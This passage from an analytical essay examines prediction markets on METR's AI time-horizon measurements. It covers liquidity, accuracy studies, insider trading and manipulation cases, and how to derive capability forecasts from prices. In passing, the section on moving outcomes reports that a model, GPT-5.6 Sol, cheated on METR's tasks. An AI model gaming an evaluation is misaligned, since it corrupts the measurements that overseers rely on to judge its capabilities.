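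Very few businesses need a METR contract as insurance either, and traders may wait a long time for a payout. Someone certain that Anthropic won't go public at $2.5 trillion or more can buy No at 99.8 cents. She will gain 0.2 cents, possibly not until the end of 2027, and a savings account would earn her more. Manifold's February market was open by July 2025 and couldn't settle until the end of the following April, so an early trader had mana in it for at least nine months.

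Traders also have to allow for a disputed resolution. Suppose the chance of a clear answer is 60%, as METR's staff estimated for the end-of-2026 question. A trader is 95% sure that YES on a threshold will pay if the answer is clear, and she treats an unclear answer as a coin toss. A YES share is then worth 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 to her, instead of the 0.95 it would be worth if a clear answer were certain. A trader who is equally sure of the opposite would also pay no more than 0.77 for NO.

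Ambiguity alone doesn't keep traders away, though. Astral Codex Ten reports that Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, then argued at length about whether a jacket he had worn counted as one. The column also lists questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI, and notes that many are distant or hard to resolve. The suit question was also hard to resolve, but the jacket was on television, many people had opinions about it, and each contract ended within weeks.

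### What more liquidity would cost

A sponsor can pay for depth. Under Hanson's scoring rule, moving an answer from *P*₀ to *P*₁ costs a trader *b* × ln((1 − *P*₀) / (1 − *P*₁)), where the sponsor chooses *b* to set the market's depth. For a move from 50% to 55% to cost $1,000, *b* has to be about $9,500. In a market with six equally likely ranges, the sponsor could then lose up to *b* ln 6, or about $17,000. Halving the depth halves this maximum loss. A foundation or an AI company could afford $17,000 for a question about METR's next measurement, but that is a lot for a hobbyist.

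A small subsidy also limits how much traders can win. With Ṁ2,000 in its pools, the February market could pay its traders as a group at most about Ṁ2,000 more than they put in. A trader might reasonably decide that this didn't justify a weekend of work on METR's task suite.

Separate markets on nearly the same question, like those on Manifold, make this worse because each needs its own subsidy. For parlays, *LOPMM* proposes a market maker that carries information from each simple bet into every combination that contains it. In simulations, running the combinations this way cost the sponsor little more than running the simple bets alone. A similar market maker might work for markets on the same METR number, but those markets are linked by arithmetic and differing rules, and these links are harder to program than a list of events that must all happen.

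Exchanges can also pay traders to post offers. Kalshi has a liquidity incentive programme and a market maker programme, and *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) cites the help pages for both. The payments go to traders who keep offers open, whether or not they know anything about the question.

Paying interest on positions compensates traders for the long wait until a market resolves. At 4% a year, it would cost $4,000 annually for every $100,000 tied up. The cost depends on open interest, not trading volume. Interest removes a reason not to trade, but it doesn't provide counterparties.

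An exchange can also reduce how much money traders tie up. If a trader buys No on five of the six ranges in a market, only one range can win, so at least four of those shares will pay $1 each. The exchange can therefore return $4 per set immediately. Polymarket does this for markets with mutually exclusive answers, and Mancino and colleagues attribute $12.1 billion of Polymarket's $28.4 billion of volume to markets of this type. Returning the money early costs the exchange almost nothing, but it only helps traders who bet on several answers at once.

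Shorter questions return traders' money sooner and give them more results to learn from. They work better for baseball than for METR's results, which come out so irregularly that a one-month question could easily close without a new one. Traders would then be betting mainly on METR's publication schedule. Twelve monthly markets would also need twelve subsidies, and about 60 traders would have to divide their attention among them.

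### Whether liquidity improves accuracy

The standard economic argument is that liquidity attracts informed traders. Someone who knows that a 40% price should be 60% can place a large bet in a liquid market before the price reaches 60%. In an illiquid market, her first small purchase moves the price most of the way there, leaving little profit. She therefore has more reason to research and trade in the liquid market.

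A deeper market is harder to correct. An informed trader needs ten times as much mana to correct a pool ten times as large. If the depth consists of offers from people who aren't paying attention, someone has to accept all of those offers before the price can move.

In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) tested this on TradeSports, an online exchange where contracts paid $10 or nothing. From March 2003 to October 2006, he recorded order books about every half hour for contracts that settled within a day, such as whether a baseball team would win or whether the Dow Jones index would rise by 50 points. He measured liquidity by spread, depth and volume.

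On TradeSports, liquid contracts were no better calibrated than illiquid ones. Long shots won somewhat less often than their prices implied and favourites somewhat more often, as in many betting markets. This bias was about as large in the liquid contracts, and in most comparisons slightly larger.

Tetlock also examined how far prices moved away from 50%, since a well-calibrated price near 0% or 100% is more informative than one in the middle. Simply comparing liquid and illiquid markets could mislead, because traders withdraw their offers when they expect news. A market might therefore become illiquid just before its price becomes informative, without one causing the other. To avoid this problem, he used trading in sports events, whose results have no bearing on stock indexes. When sports trading was busy, the stock index contracts became less liquid, perhaps because some traders were watching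 the games.

When those traders were distracted, the index prices became more informative. In Tetlock's illustration, a contract priced at 75 with a 2-point spread would have been priced at about 83 with a 4-point spread. Greater liquidity made prices significantly less informative in four of his six tests, and the other two showed no clear effect.

He traced this to limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a set price. During an event, after a burst of three trades within a minute, people who accepted these offers earned more than 1%, and the people who had posted them lost as much because they had left them open while others were reacting to news. But before the event started, traders with standing offers earned about 1%, because they took the other side of bets that contained no information and kept the price from moving too far.

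Old limit orders could delay price changes in a METR market in the same way, but a delay of several minutes, which matters a great deal in a three-hour baseball game, hardly matters in a market that stays open for nine months. Tetlock also excluded contracts with less than $100 of volume or a spread above 10 points, so his study compares markets that have adequate liquidity with markets that have plenty, and can't show what happens when there is almost none.

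Kalshi's more recent data show a similar pattern over a much wider range of volumes. Bürgi and colleagues divided 46,282 contracts into five groups by total volume and compared the last price before closing with the outcome. Average volume was about $1,500 in the smallest group and $281,000 in the largest. Their estimates imply that contracts with a last price of 5 cents won about 2.8% of the time in the smallest group and 3.5% in the largest. The gap between price and win rate was therefore only about a third smaller in the largest group, despite nearly 200 times the volume. When contracts were grouped by average transaction size instead, the bias was greatest in the fifth with the largest transactions.

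Mancino and colleagues appear to find a much bigger benefit. They scored Polymarket's largest markets for attention, combining volume, number of transactions and number of wallets, and compared prices a week before resolution with the outcomes. Their figures imply an average gap between price and outcome of about 8 points in the quarter of markets with the most attention and 18 points in the rest.

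But their measure can't separate accuracy from the difficulty of the question. A price of 60% on an event with a 60% chance is exactly right, yet it will end up 40 or 60 points from the outcome. The busiest markets may simply have included more questions whose answers were obvious a week ahead. They also included the 2024 US presidential election, which was close, attracted more money than anything else in the sample and counts as a failure. All the markets came from Polymarket's top 1,000, so this study also leaves out thinly traded ones.

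Comparing forecasts of the same election from several sources is fairer. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored forecasts of the 2024 US elections by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the national race, the four markets without betting caps scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three forecasts based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. However, these scores all depend on a single outcome, so any source that gave Donald Trump a higher chance was bound to score better once he had won.

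The races for the House of Representatives are more relevant to AI markets. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Kalshi scored 0.241 on these races, barely better than a coin toss, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. A trader who believed FiveThirtyEight could have made money against Kalshi's prices, but too few people did so in those six days to correct them. Twenty-four races on one night aren't much evidence, and the contracts were new as well as thinly traded. Still, this is the only group of races in which Crane and Strumpf found that a polling model beat Kalshi.

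The exchange with the most volume did worst in one comparison, though the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the same elections. In it, 93% of markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had by far the most volume. But the exchanges listed different questions, and one that lists more close contests will get more of them wrong. When Crane and Strumpf compared the exchanges on the same contests, Kalshi and Polymarket had similar accuracy in every group, and PredictIt was less accurate than both in the national race.

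The evidence closest to the METR markets comes from Manifold. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, nudged prices in 817 markets and found that the errors lasted longer in markets with fewer traders and less activity. Because they randomized which markets they nudged, the difficulty of the questions can't explain why prices moved in the direction of the nudge. Manifold's prices are nevertheless well calibrated overall, according to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), so a thin market isn't necessarily inaccurate, though it has fewer people to notice a mistake.

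Together, these studies suggest that adding liquidity improves accuracy most when a market has very little, and helps little beyond a moderate level. Manifold's horizon markets are near the low end of liquidity. They have 30 to 90 traders each, and a few more who had read METR's methods closely would probably improve the prices more than another Ṁ2,000 in the pools, though the extra money might attract those traders.

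## Who trades, inside information and manipulation

Many traders in the METR markets seem to start from METR's trend line. In early January 2026, the record time horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, from late November. Extending that by three months, to the end of February, gives 6.5 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 8.1 hours if it doubles every four. That fits the price of 57% for "6 to 8 hours". Traders who extrapolate like this add no information beyond what METR has published, but they keep a rumour from moving the price very far.

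Others think progress is speeding up and will outpace the trend line. The clearest example is jim, who kept raising his offer for "16 hours or more" in early February. A trend line can't show a change of pace until several new models have come out, so someone who follows the AI companies closely may notice the change sooner. METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, was far above either extrapolation but below the range jim wanted to buy.

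Terminator2, which argued that METR's central estimate should count, appears to be a bot, since a robot symbol marks its Ṁ100 purchase of "8 to 16 hours" in the Manifold comments. It said that METR had already published the 14.5-hour result and that 25% was too high for the top range. That range would win only if METR changed its method in a way that sharply raised the result, or if another February model beat 16 hours. Terminator2 didn't discuss a downward revision, but METR would have had to cut the figure by 45% to take it below 8 hours, and the actual correction was 17%.

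Bots like this one can move public information into the price quickly. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, they account for a large portion of trading on Manifold and try to profit from mispricing. They are less useful for a question like the one another trader asked Terminator2, about what would happen if xAI's Grok 4.20 measured above 16 hours.

The human traders may also have a lot in common. In an informal and possibly self-selected survey that Rasooly and Rozzi cite, most Manifold users were aligned with or interested in the rationalist movement, an online community centred on careful reasoning, and many were interested in effective altruism. People who read the same forecasts tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their opinions doesn't remove a shared mistake. If the errors of any two among *n* traders have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

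*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent traders. With 60 traders and a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, that comes to about three.

### Play money and real money

Mana can't be exchanged for dollars, but until 2024 users could turn Ṁ100 into a $1 donation to charity. That April, Manifold announced that it would cut the rate by 90% after a short grace period. Over the following week, the value of donations to the most popular fund rose more than 200-fold, so users cared about the money. At the new rate, the Ṁ2,000 in the February market's pools would be worth $2 to a charity. Reputation is probably a stronger motive in the METR markets. Manifold ranks its users by monthly earnings and shows them how accurate they have been, and one successful trader called doing well there "somewhat of a badge of honour".

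In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) tested whether people forecast better when they can lose real money. They compared two markets on 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003. Traders bet dollars on TradeSports and play money on NewsFutures, where those with the most play money could bid for a few prizes worth hundreds of dollars. For each game, they used the last price before noon that day. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures, while the average contract on TradeSports drew $7,530.

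The two sites were about equally accurate. The average gap between price and outcome was 43.9 points on TradeSports and 43.6 on NewsFutures, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to do research. But someone can be rich in dollars because of an inheritance, whereas on a play-money site the only way to get rich is to have predicted well, so the largest bets tend to come from the best forecasters. (Manifold is a partial exception, since users can buy mana.)

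The result may not carry over to AI. Newspapers and television already analyse every football team, and bookmakers publish odds, so traders have little left to discover. The two sites' prices differed by only 3.4 points on average, so neither could have been much more accurate than the other. A trader betting on METR's horizon might have to do a lot of her own research, and a place on a leaderboard might not be enough reward for it.

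More recent comparisons include Manifold, though none is about AI measurements. Rasooly and Rozzi cite one in which Manifold did better than traditional prediction markets on the 2022 US midterm elections, and another in which it scored slightly worse than Metaculus. Manifold also ran real-money markets between September 2024 and February 2025, using a currency called Sweepcash that users could withdraw at close to one dollar per unit. These markets had the same site and pricing formula as Manifold's play-money markets, so they allow an unusually clean comparison between the two. The manipulation experiment described below used them.

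### What insiders know

An employee of an AI company may know when its next model will come out and how it did on internal tests. If someone at Anthropic had known in early January that Opus 4.6 would score between 8 and 16 hours, she could have bought shares in that range at 13%. In the last available copy of the market, those shares were at 92%, about seven times as much. But she couldn't have learned METR's score from internal tests, and her bet also depended on METR testing the model before the deadline.

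METR's staff know more about the exact number. They see results before publication, know which models are in the queue, and hear about errors before outsiders do. There is no documented case of METR or laboratory staff trading on this kind of information in the horizon markets.

OpenAI fired an employee over trading on a real-money exchange. According to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

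The firing may be part of a wider pattern. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see each wallet's trades but not who owns it. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), the data firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets around events such as the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Traders used thirteen new wallets to bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser. The owner of another new wallet won over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after his removal in November 2023, then stopped trading from it.

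This suggests insider trading but doesn't prove it. Thirteen wallets may belong to one person, who may have read a leak or copied someone else. A search for suspicious winners among hundreds of thousands of wallets will also turn up some people who were lucky.

The most detailed allegations concern Google's annual list of popular searches. CryptoPotato's *Google Engineer Accused of Turning Secret Search Data* reports prosecutors' allegation that the engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, looked at confidential rankings on 15 October 2025 and bet the next day that Kendrick Lamar would be the most searched person of the year. Prosecutors say that on 27 November he saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar, and about three hours later he bet on d4vd, whose market odds were close to zero. They allege that he risked about $2.75 million in at least 23 markets and made about $1.2 million.

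If the allegations are true, the November bets moved prices towards the right answer a week before Google published it. The October bets moved them away from it, because the confidential rankings were still changing. An AI company's early test results could mislead a trader in the same way, because a model may change before release and METR's estimate has a wide margin of error.

### What employers, exchanges and the law forbid

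OpenAI's policy now explicitly covers prediction markets, but Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that few of the more than 100 companies it contacted had explicit rules. OpenAI forbids the use of confidential information "for personal gain", and it's unclear whether that includes winning mana, the play money used on Manifold.

The exchanges' attitude toward insiders has changed. Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information because their bets were a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi has since punished several of them. It accused a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast of trading about $4,000 on his videos with "near-perfect" success, and Pollard (2026) reports that the editor was then fired. CryptoPotato reports that Kalshi also fined three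 political candidates and banned them for five years for betting on their own elections. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with direct influence over an event from trading on it, even if they have no secret information. According to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026), some exchanges prohibit more than federal authorities may be able to prosecute.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) treats insider trading in these contracts as fraud. Managers who trade their company's shares on secret information break the law because they owe a duty to shareholders. A prediction contract has no shareholders, so the CFTC has to show misappropriation, meaning that the trader used confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, such as an employer.

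National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* lists four cases the CFTC had brought by autumn 2026. Besides the Google engineer, they involved a soldier accused of making about $400,000 from secret plans for an operation in Venezuela, and a teleprompter operator who allegedly knew what President Trump was about to say. The fourth was against George Santos, a former congressman who bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The CFTC charged him with manipulation, alleging that he had misled people about whether he would go. It didn't accuse him of insider trading, because the information was his own.

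On this reasoning, an OpenAI employee who bets on a secret release date or a METR employee who bets on an unpublished result could face charges. An AI company that bet on its own release date would be more like Santos, because it would be using its own information, but a misleading hint from its chief executive about the date could count as manipulation. A separate provision bars trading on confidential information misappropriated from the federal government, which might affect officials who test unreleased models.

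The courts haven't settled how far the law reaches. The CFTC has authority over these contracts only if they are swaps, which generally means that the event could have economic consequences. That is much easier to argue for a contract on an invasion than for one on a list of popular searches. A major AI release moves share prices, so a contract on one is probably closer to the invasion contract, while a contract on METR's time horizon would be somewhere in between. Spagnuolo lives in Switzerland, and his lawyers also argue that he traded outside the United States. In early September, they asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

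On 3 December 2026, the CFTC proposed 226 pages of rules to protect small traders, summarised in The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026). Exchanges would have to keep customers' money separate and stop promoters from hiding their ties to the platform. The next day, the CFTC finalised a rule asserting its authority to approve certain controversial contracts, according to Keely's *CFTC Rule Adds New Twist To Prediction Markets' Legal Brawl* (2026). Many states regard the exchanges as illegal gambling businesses, and the dispute could reach the Supreme Court.

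### Whether insiders help

The case for letting insiders trade is that a market meant to forecast METR's next result benefits most from traders who have seen the data. If they are excluded, the price reflects only outsiders' guesses.

How much the public gains from insider trading depends on when insiders trade. The 13 wallets that bet before OpenAI's browser launch may have made the price more accurate, but only for a few hours, and it's hard to think of a decision that anyone could have improved in that time. Insiders have little reason to bet early, since their money would be tied up for longer and the plan might change.

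Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a contract stands at 50 cents, a tenth of the people who trade it already know the answer, and the rest buy Yes or No at random. Traders who buy Yes are then right 55% of the time, so a market maker loses money on average if he sells Yes for less than 55 cents or, by the same reasoning, buys it for more than 45. Uninformed traders lose money to this 10-cent spread, and if many of them leave, insiders make up a larger share of those who remain and the spread widens. On Manifold, the pool keeps quoting prices regardless, so its sponsor and people with open limit orders bear the losses.

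Insider trading also harms people who never trade. The CFTC's director of enforcement, David Miller, rejects the idea that it is a "victimless crime" and says that the victims are those whose information is misappropriated. For example, a competitor could infer a launch date from a sudden jump in price. Landymore (2026) argues in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that the stakes can be much higher.

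The METR markets can get most of the benefit without these drawbacks if METR and the AI companies publish what they know, as METR's staff did with their general expectations when they answered Nikola's poll. Traders can then use that information to set prices.

### Moving the price

A manipulator trades to push the price away from its accurate level. For example, a campaigner for or against AI regulation might want an article to quote a misleadingly high or low chance of a 32-hour horizon. Economists have often assumed that such attempts fail quickly, because other traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. When the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses in the 1990s and cancelled them before the race, their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes.

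Rasooly and Rozzi tested the assumption on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. They bought YES in the first group until the price rose 5 points, bought NO in the second until it fell 5 points, and made no trades in the third. They excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and any that would have cost more than Ṁ200 (about $2 at the time) to move.

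The bets opened a 10-point gap between the YES and NO groups. If other traders had corrected the prices, it would have closed.

| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

So more than half of the distortion was still there after two months, for at most $2 per market.

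Part of the explanation is that people learn from prices. A trader who sees a market at 55% may conclude that other traders know something she doesn't and raise her own estimate. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 traders who did not treat the price as evidence eventually undid about 40% of a nudge, while traders who adopted the price as their own belief undid none of it. The nudges may also have worked because they were small. A jump from 20% to 80% would look suspicious, whereas 55% is as plausible as 50%.

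Traders seemed to correct the nudge faster when they had an independent forecast to compare with the price. Where Metaculus had the same question, they corrected 47% of the nudge within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, although that difference could be due to chance. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, 37% of the nudge was gone after a week. The METR markets have about that many traders, who can also check the price against METR's trend line, so a nudge there would probably fade faster than average but could still last for weeks.

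Real money didn't make much difference. The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 Sweepcash markets with nudges of 4 points, which cost them an average of $15.72. Prices in the YES group were still higher than in the NO group on every recorded day. Among markets with recent trading, prices recovered from 43% of the nudge in Sweepcash markets and 51% in mana markets, which is roughly the same given the small sample.

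Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet in each market, and they think a real manipulator could do better by continuing to buy. They also mention persuasion through comments, which they didn't test. This might work well in the METR markets, where a confidently stated calculation posted under the question may reach most of its traders.

### Moving the outcome

Some people could change the result of a METR market instead of its price. The February market counted only models released by the 28th, so a company could have kept its model out by releasing it a day after the cutoff. METR decides which models to test, in what order, and when to publish, so it can determine whether a result arrives before a market's deadline. It also decides how to score runs in which a model cheats, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

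There's no sign that anyone has made these choices with a bet in mind. A company wouldn't postpone a product to win mana, and even the trading in Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation is small compared with the cost of a delayed launch. An employee is a more realistic worry, since she could profit from a delay while her employer paid for it.

This would be a serious problem for a real-money contract on METR's horizon. Before listing a self-certified contract, an exchange must attest that the contract is not readily susceptible to manipulation. Former CFTC commissioners debated that standard in November, as reported in The Block's *Kalshi's Quintenz says insider trading is 'just easier to see'* (2026). Brian Quintenz, who now sits on Kalshi's board, called it a judgement call that the CFTC should explain. Dan Berkovitz wanted exchanges to limit who can trade, citing contracts on whether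 a person will say a certain word, where that person alone can decide the outcome.

METR's time horizon figure is fairly hard to control, because the models still have to do the tasks. But a small group can affect whether and when it is published. An exchange would have to bar that group and the staff of every major AI company from trading. A contract on the fitted doubling time would be less exposed to manipulation than one on the highest horizon, since delaying one model would usually affect only one of the points used to fit the trend.

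## From market prices to a forecast of capability

Most people look up a METR market to get a forecast rather than to bet. They want to know how long a time horizon to expect and how fast it is growing, and they have to work out both from the prices.

### From six prices to one number

A copy of the August 2026 market on Manifold, stored on 7 February 2026, lists six prices, which may be a few weeks older than the copy. The prices add up to 101% because of rounding, so the first step is to divide each one by 1.01. The second is to calculate a running total, starting with the shortest range.

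| Record by the end of August 2026 | Price | Rescaled | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 8% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 32% | 31.7% | 43.6% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 36% | 35.6% | 79.2% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 16% | 15.8% | 95.0% |
| 24 hours or more | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |

The median is the horizon that the record is as likely to exceed as to miss. The running total is 43.6% at 12 hours, so it needs another 6.4 points to reach 50%. The next range holds 35.6 points, which puts the median 18% of the way through it. Horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to measure that 18% on a logarithmic scale:

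12 × (16 / 12)^0.18 ≈ 12.6 hours.

The same method puts the middle half of the forecast between about 9.5 and 15.5 hours. It can't produce an average, because the top range has no upper limit. If the 5% in that range stood for 300 hours instead of 30, the average would rise by more than 13 hours, but the median wouldn't change. The median is easier to get from a threshold market. On Manifold, traders gave a 53% chance of more than 20 hours by the end of 2026 and a 45% chance of more than 21, so their median was about 20.4 hours.

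The implied growth rate also depends on the starting point. The median of 12.6 hours is 2.47 doublings above GPT-5's 2.28 hours in early August 2025, which implies one doubling every 5.2 months. But METR's new task suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon to 3.57 hours. The median is 1.82 doublings above that, or one every 7 months.

Both calculations use the same trader forecast in hours, but they lead to different conclusions. A doubling time of 5.2 months suggests that traders expect faster progress than METR's original estimate of one doubling every 7 months, while a doubling time of 7 months suggests that they expect no speed-up. A doubling time is only meaningful if the starting and ending figures are based on the same tasks, and it is uncertain whether they are here. The market resolves on METR's headline figure, which has come from the new suite since late January, so the calculation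 for trades made after that should start from 3.57 hours. Earlier traders were probably thinking of the old suite. One trader in Manifold's doubling-time market warned of the same problem, writing that after the revision "the doubling time will look longer than it is".

A more recent starting point reduces the problem, because METR revised its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 much less than its figure for GPT-5. From Opus 4.5 in late November, the median implies a doubling every 6.6 months using the old figure and every 7.4 months using the new one.

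These calculations also assume that the record-setting model comes out on the last day of August. If it came out at the end of June, the doubling time would fall from 5.2 months to 4.4. That would still be a slowdown, since Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. Had that pace continued from GPT-5's original figure, the record would have reached about 29 hours by the end of August, in a range to which traders gave a 5% chance.

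### Prices that assume METR publishes a number

Manifold reverses the trades if the creator cancels a market, so the price is the conditional probability that the record falls in a range, given that METR publishes a usable number. Let *q* be the chance that a range wins if the market resolves normally, and *r* the chance that the market resolves normally. Someone who buys a share at price *p* gains *q* − *p* on average if the market resolves normally and nothing if it doesn't, so her expected gain is *r*(*q* − *p*). That is zero when *p* equals *q*, whatever *r* is. If the chance of a usable number were 60%, the 21% that traders gave to 16 hours or more would mean only about a 13% chance of METR reporting such a figure.

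Cancellation distorts the price because METR is most likely to lose its ability to measure the horizon when models become very good. To take invented numbers, suppose every trader thinks the best model's horizon is equally likely to be above or below 16 hours. METR can publish a usable number 90% of the time if the horizon is below 16 hours, but only 30% of the time if it is above. There is then a 45% chance that METR publishes a number below 16 hours and a 15% chance that it publishes one above. The market refunds trades in the remaining 40% of cases, so a fair price for "16 hours or more" is 15 / 60, or 25%, although traders think the true chance is 50%. Any market that refunds trades when measurement fails would understate the chance of a long horizon in the same way if longer horizons are harder to measure.

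A trader on Manifold's question about a 3-hour horizon at 80% reliability wrote, "At this point, I'd bet on n/a". Doing so would require a separate market on whether the measurement will fail. A commenter on the doubling-time market mentioned one and asked whether an ambiguous result would cancel the doubling-time market or rule out the impossible ranges and split the payout among the remaining ones. Under the second rule, prices would no longer be conditional, because traders would have to factor in how they expect the payout to be split.

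### The cost of waiting

Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within two years and a Yes share costs 10 cents. A No share costs 90 cents and returns 97 cents on average. A savings account at 4% would also turn 90 cents into 97 cents in two years, without any risk. Nobody has a financial reason to push the price down, so it can stay near 10 cents until the deadline gets closer.

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes why this cost distorts prices as well as reducing trade. At a price of 10 cents, a buyer ties up 10 cents per share and a seller ties up 90, so waiting costs the seller nine times as much. At 90 cents, the buyer bears the larger cost. As a result, prices end up too close to 50 cents.

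Mana earns no bank interest, but traders can pay interest to borrow it. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced loans at 0.03% a day, which comes to about 8% over the nearly nine months from 7 February to the August market's closing date. A trader who had to borrow at that rate would lose mana by betting against even an impossible range if it was priced below roughly 7%. The shortest and longest ranges in the August market stood at 4% and 5%, so their prices are almost useless for telling a small chance from no chance. Some traders have idle mana or free loans, which lowers their cost. One Manifold user doubted that returns keep people out of distant markets, and instead blamed the lack of feedback and asked whether the site would still exist in 2029.

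Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which traders stay out of a market. If traders want at least a 10% return for waiting and the price is 80 cents, a buyer needs to believe the chance is above 88%, and a seller needs to believe it is below 78%. Someone who thinks it is 85% does not trade, although she believes the price is 5 cents too low. Above 91 cents, no trader who wants that return would buy.

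They then compared prices with outcomes in 1,787 markets that lasted about a month or longer on Intrade, an early real-money exchange. Contracts at 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time, and contracts at 80 cents paid off 87.4% of the time. This bias was stronger more than 100 days before a market ended, and much stronger in politics than elsewhere. Buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it would have earned an average of 9.55%, but a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing.

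Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from waiting. Maresca simulated markets with traders run by large language models, which let him fix the true probability and give the traders the same information whether the market lasted four days or two years. The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 points, compared with about 6 in theory and 4.7 to 10.9 in Page and Clemen's data. It reduced participation much more, from 75% of the traders' wealth to 17%. Paying interest on positions, as Kalshi and Polymarket now do, raised participation to 62%. Language models may trade more rationally than people, which could partly explain the small bias. In real markets, traders also know less about distant events, which could account for some of the errors on Intrade.

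Prices set long before an outcome is known can still beat the alternatives. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared 964 polls from five US presidential elections with same-day prices in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. But these contracts paid out in proportion to a party's share of the vote, which is usually near 50%. At prices near the middle of the range, buyers and sellers tie up about the same amount of money, so the cost of waiting doesn't push the price either way.

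### Correcting for long shots

Overpriced long shots and underpriced favourites also turn up in markets that end soon, so waiting can't be the whole explanation. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the pattern in 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with a simple correction. Leaving out a constant, it is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the price and *P* the frequency with which such contracts pay. If *b* is 1, prices are accurate. More than a month before the end, the average on Kalshi was 1.32, so a contract at 70 cents really had about a 75% chance.

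The correction differs a lot by subject. At the same distance, *b* was 1.74 for sports and 0.96 for entertainment, and Le has no category for AI. With the average value, the August market's 21% for "16 hours or more" becomes 15%. With the sports value it falls to 9%, and with the entertainment value it rises slightly to 22%. The median moves only from 12.6 hours to at most 12.8, because the correction leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. The bias therefore matters little for a central estimate but a great deal when planning for an unusually capable model.

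Even the direction of the bias depends on how trades are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses data from 588 million Polymarket trades. Taken together, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar. At that rate, a 5-cent contract would pay out about 4% of the time. The loss was 6.3 cents with each contract weighted equally, but the same purchases gained 4.1 cents when related contracts were grouped into events and each event was weighted equally. Results for technology markets also varied with the weighting. Long shots tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts, which is a reason to be suspicious of the outer ranges in a six-way market.

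How a creator divides the possible answers may also matter. Page and Clemen cite experiments in which people start by giving every listed answer the same probability and then adjust too little. In the August market, three ranges lie below 12 hours and three above, so a trader who knew nothing and spread her mana evenly would produce a median of exactly 12 hours, uncomfortably close to the market's 12.6. But an earlier copy on Manifold with the same ranges implies a median of 8.9 hours, so traders were able to move away from 12.

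*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a forum post, offers some evidence that early prices in Manifold's yes-or-no markets were about 8 points too high on average. Prices in a range market have to total 100%, so they can't all be too high. The author decided to withdraw the post after a reader pointed out that he had selected markets using information that nobody had at the time of the forecast, such as when they would resolve.

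### Whose probability a price is

Even without any of these distortions, a price may not be the average of what traders believe. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, imagines traders with equal budgets who each bet everything on the side they think is underpriced. Every Yes share needs a matching No share. If a fraction *s* of the traders buy Yes at price *p*, this requires

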